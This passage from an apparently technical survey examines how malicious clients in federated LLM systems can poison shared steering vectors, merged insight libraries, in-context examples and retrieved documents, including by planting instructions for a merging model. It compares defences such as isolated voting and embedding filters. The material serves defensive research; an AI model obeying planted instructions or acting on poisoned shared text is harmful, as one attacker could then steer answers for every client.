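where $\bar a_l$ and $\bar m_l$ come from the clients' examples. With every $\lambda$ at 0 and every $\beta$ at 1, the model runs as usual. The clients tune these coefficients on their own data, and the server averages them over several rounds. For a model with 32 layers and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, a client would send about 262,000 numbers once and then 128 coefficients per round. Li and colleagues report that clients need less than a twentieth of the computation of federated fine-tuning and about a ten-thousandth of the communication.

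With ten clients, averaging dilutes a malicious vector of ordinary size to a tenth of its strength, but as with soft prompts, the formula does not limit the size of the numbers. The coefficients $\lambda$ have the same weakness. Suppose a malicious client has spoiled the average vector, and the nine honest clients notice the harm and set $\lambda$ to 0. If the malicious client reports $\lambda = 10$, the average is 1, and the harmful vector enters every client's model at full strength. Medians and trimmed means would apply here unchanged because the messages are lists of numbers, but they would still handle honest minorities poorly.

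### A shared library of insights

In *Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), a model at the server merges what the clients write. In each round, every client's agent works on its own tasks, reflects on what it did and writes a short account of any technique worth reusing. The server's model groups related accounts, combines them with the existing library of insights and sends the updated library to every client. An account can contribute to several insights, each of which may draw on clients working in different fields.

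One insight is that agents whose web searches keep failing should go directly to official websites. Without the library, an agent that had to list five technology conferences ran out of time after 79 tool calls and scored 0, but with the library it needed 39 calls and scored 0.98. The library raised scores by an average of 11.9 points across seven sets of tasks, ranging from office work to science questions and programming.

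The closest thing to an attack test in any of these systems is an accident of the models involved. Yao and colleagues built shared material from the work of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose accounts contained many errors, and gave it to a stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash. These are the stronger model's scores in per cent on two collections of everyday agent tasks:

| Shared material | PinchBench, original tasks | PinchBench, new tasks | ClawEval |
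|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 84.7 | 56.5 |
| All accounts, unmerged | 73.9 | 69.4 | 43.9 |
| Merged library | 89.9 | 87.4 | 69.4 |

Passing on the faulty text unchanged lowered scores by 10 to 15 points, while merging it first raised them by 3 to 13 points. A server that only joins its clients' text can therefore hurt performance even when every client is honest. The result is weaker evidence about malicious clients. A weak model's mistakes vary from task to task, so a merging model can compare them with better accounts, but colluding clients could all submit the same false technique with a convincing justification.

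An attacker could also put instructions for the merging model in its account. If the model followed them, one client could control the whole library's contents. Because scores keep improving as more agents take part, Yao and colleagues conclude that no single agent dominates the library. That is reassuring about honest agents, but it does not show that one agent cannot insert a harmful insight. On average, the libraries had about 25 entries and an agent used around two, so a false entry on a common task could affect many clients. Some of the tested agents read email and changed task lists.

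### Poisoned examples and documents

*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024) describes an attack on single models in which attackers alter some of the solved examples in a prompt to make the answers worse. The changes have to be small and blend in with the other examples. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), the attack lowered accuracy by up to 10% in tests on models that included GPT-4.

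Examples can also carry a backdoor when all their labels are correct. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), the attacker inserts an innocuous sentence into some of the negative film reviews in the prompt and leaves their labels unchanged. This is meant to make the model associate the sentence with the negative label and apply that label to any new review containing it. A server that checked only the labels of its clients' examples would miss the attack. However, the attacker in this study controls how the whole prompt is put together, and a single client among ten would not have that control.

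Fed-ICL and AsynDBT avoid some of this risk because their clients do not share examples. A malicious client's examples therefore affect only its own output, but the client can still send false answers or a harmful prompt fragment.

More evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question after reading documents found by a search. This resembles the tool-use system of Wu and colleagues, with documents in place of clients' summaries. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) placed one malicious document among ten. When the model read all ten together, it gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer for 24% to 65% of questions, depending on the model, the attack and the dataset. One document in ten could therefore determine more than half the answers, which cannot happen when ten clients each cast one vote.

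### Isolate, answer and vote

The server can't average text, but it can limit each client's influence by asking the model the same question once per client, showing it only that client's text each time, and counting the answers. If one text contains hidden instructions, they can corrupt only one answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for retrieved documents in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. When clients produce the answers themselves, as in Fed-ICL, the server can count those directly.

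An earlier federated system used agreement between users to improve accuracy rather than to stop attackers. *Federated Prompting and Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Improving LLMs Answering* (2023) describes a server that collects differently worded versions of a question, keeps the most consistent answer and uses it as a worked example for related questions.

Suppose ten clients, two of them malicious, vote on whether the answer to a question is A or B:

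| Honest votes | Malicious pair votes for | Total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for A, 2 for B | A | 8 to 2 | A |
| 6 for A, 2 for B | B | 6 to 4 | A |
| 4 for A, 4 for B | A | 6 to 4 | A |
| 4 for A, 4 for B | B | 4 to 6 | B |

An answer is safe if its lead among the honest votes is larger than the number of malicious clients. With six honest votes for A and two for B, A wins whatever the two malicious clients do. If A leads by exactly two, they can force a tie, and if the honest votes are split four to four, they can decide the result.

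The server receives only the totals, and either division of the honest clients can produce a six-to-four vote. Given a known limit of two malicious clients, only a lead of more than two votes for A guarantees that most honest clients prefer A. With a smaller lead, the server could decline to answer or use the model's answer without any client's text, but it would then sometimes discard an answer that most honest clients supported.

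Like the median, voting does not help the honest minority. If the two clients that vote for B serve customers for whom B is correct, they lose in the first two cases, even when the malicious pair supports them. If the correct answer differs between clients, each client needs to be able to override the shared answer.

### Why free text is harder

Counting votes works when there are few possible answers and everyone writes them the same way. Xiang and colleagues point out that a simple vote treats "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. If eight honest clients all gave the right answer in different words, each version would get one vote, and two malicious clients that sent identical sentences would win with two votes.

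Xiang and colleagues extract the keywords from each answer, count each keyword once per answer and discard the rarer ones. They then ask a language model to write a final answer from the remaining keywords, without showing it the original text. If the model were instead asked to decide which answers mean the same thing, it would have to read the malicious ones, which might contain instructions. If the server requires three mentions, two malicious clients cannot introduce a word by themselves or remove one that three honest clients used. They can decide whether the server keeps a word with one or two honest mentions, because adding their own can bring it up to three.

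Keywords lose much of the meaning of a long answer, so Xiang and colleagues build longer answers one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The model uses each document separately to give every possible next token a probability, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across documents. No document can therefore add more than 1 to any token's total. If the two highest totals are too close, the system uses the token the model would choose without any documents. A federated version would be slow if the clients ran their own models, because every client would have to send probabilities for each token of the answer.

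On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the defence answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for a model that read all the documents together. Xiang and colleagues assumed a limit on the number of malicious documents, which in most tests was one in ten. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that no attacker within the limit could make the answer wrong. Without the defence, they could prove this for none of the questions. In simulated attacks, including hidden instructions, the defence reduced the attacker's success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

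### The price of isolation

Quan and colleagues compared isolation with a filter of their own. For each document, they measure how much reading it changes an encoder's internal representation of the question. They subtract the average change, find the geometric median of what remains, and discard documents that lie far from it or from their nearest neighbours. The model then reads the remaining documents together. These figures, in per cent, are averages over three language models and, for attack success, three attacks with one malicious document in ten:

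| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents together, accuracy without attack | 73 | 73 | 82 |
| Isolation, accuracy without attack | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| Filter, accuracy without attack | 68 | 66 | 76 |
| All documents together, attack success | 41 | 56 | 33 |
| Isolation, attack success | 12 | 28 | 7 |
| Filter, attack success | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Isolation did worst on HotpotQA, where many questions require facts from two documents. A model that reads one document at a time cannot combine those facts, so accuracy fell by 17 points even without an attack. Many honest answers were probably wrong or missing, which would leave fewer correct answers to outweigh a malicious one. Isolation also took about three seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with half a second for reading all the documents together.

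The filter looks like the better choice for retrieved documents, but it suits clients with differing data poorly. It keeps at most half of the documents, which loses little information when they repeat one another. If ten clients each knew about different tools, the server would discard the knowledge of at least five. The filter's proof requires an honest majority, with the honest documents close together and the malicious ones apart from them. In the experiments, performance dropped sharply once four or five of the ten documents were malicious. Quan and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot access the encoder, but a malicious client would have access if the filter ran on the client's device.

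Voting has a similar problem when clients' knowledge does not overlap. If only one honest client knows a tool, the other honest clients can only abstain. One malicious client can then tie the vote and two can win it, even among a hundred clients. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and aim for protection only where useful honest documents outnumber malicious ones.

### Useful text is the hardest to check

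The results with honest clients suggest that text is most valuable when it contains information that clients could not have worked out themselves. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the library merged across clients scored 92.2% on new PinchBench tasks, compared with 77.4% when each agent's accounts were merged separately. A rule that accepted only what several clients had independently reported would probably lose part of the benefit of sharing across clients.

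As a compromise, a server could require support from several clients before passing on advice that leads an agent to send messages, change files or call an outside service, and be more lenient with advice on how to structure a report. This would work only if the server could tell the two kinds of advice apart, and it would have to do so by judging text that an attacker may have written.

A simple experiment would settle most of these questions. Researchers could replace one honest client's message with a malicious one in each system, then compare the result with the original run and with a run that leaves that client out. The second comparison would separate the harm done by the malicious message from the loss of the honest client's knowledge, which also lowers accuracy when clients' knowledge does not overlap. Repeating the test with two colluding clients, and with joined, merged and separately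 counted text, would show how well each way of combining messages protects the system and how much it harms honest clients.
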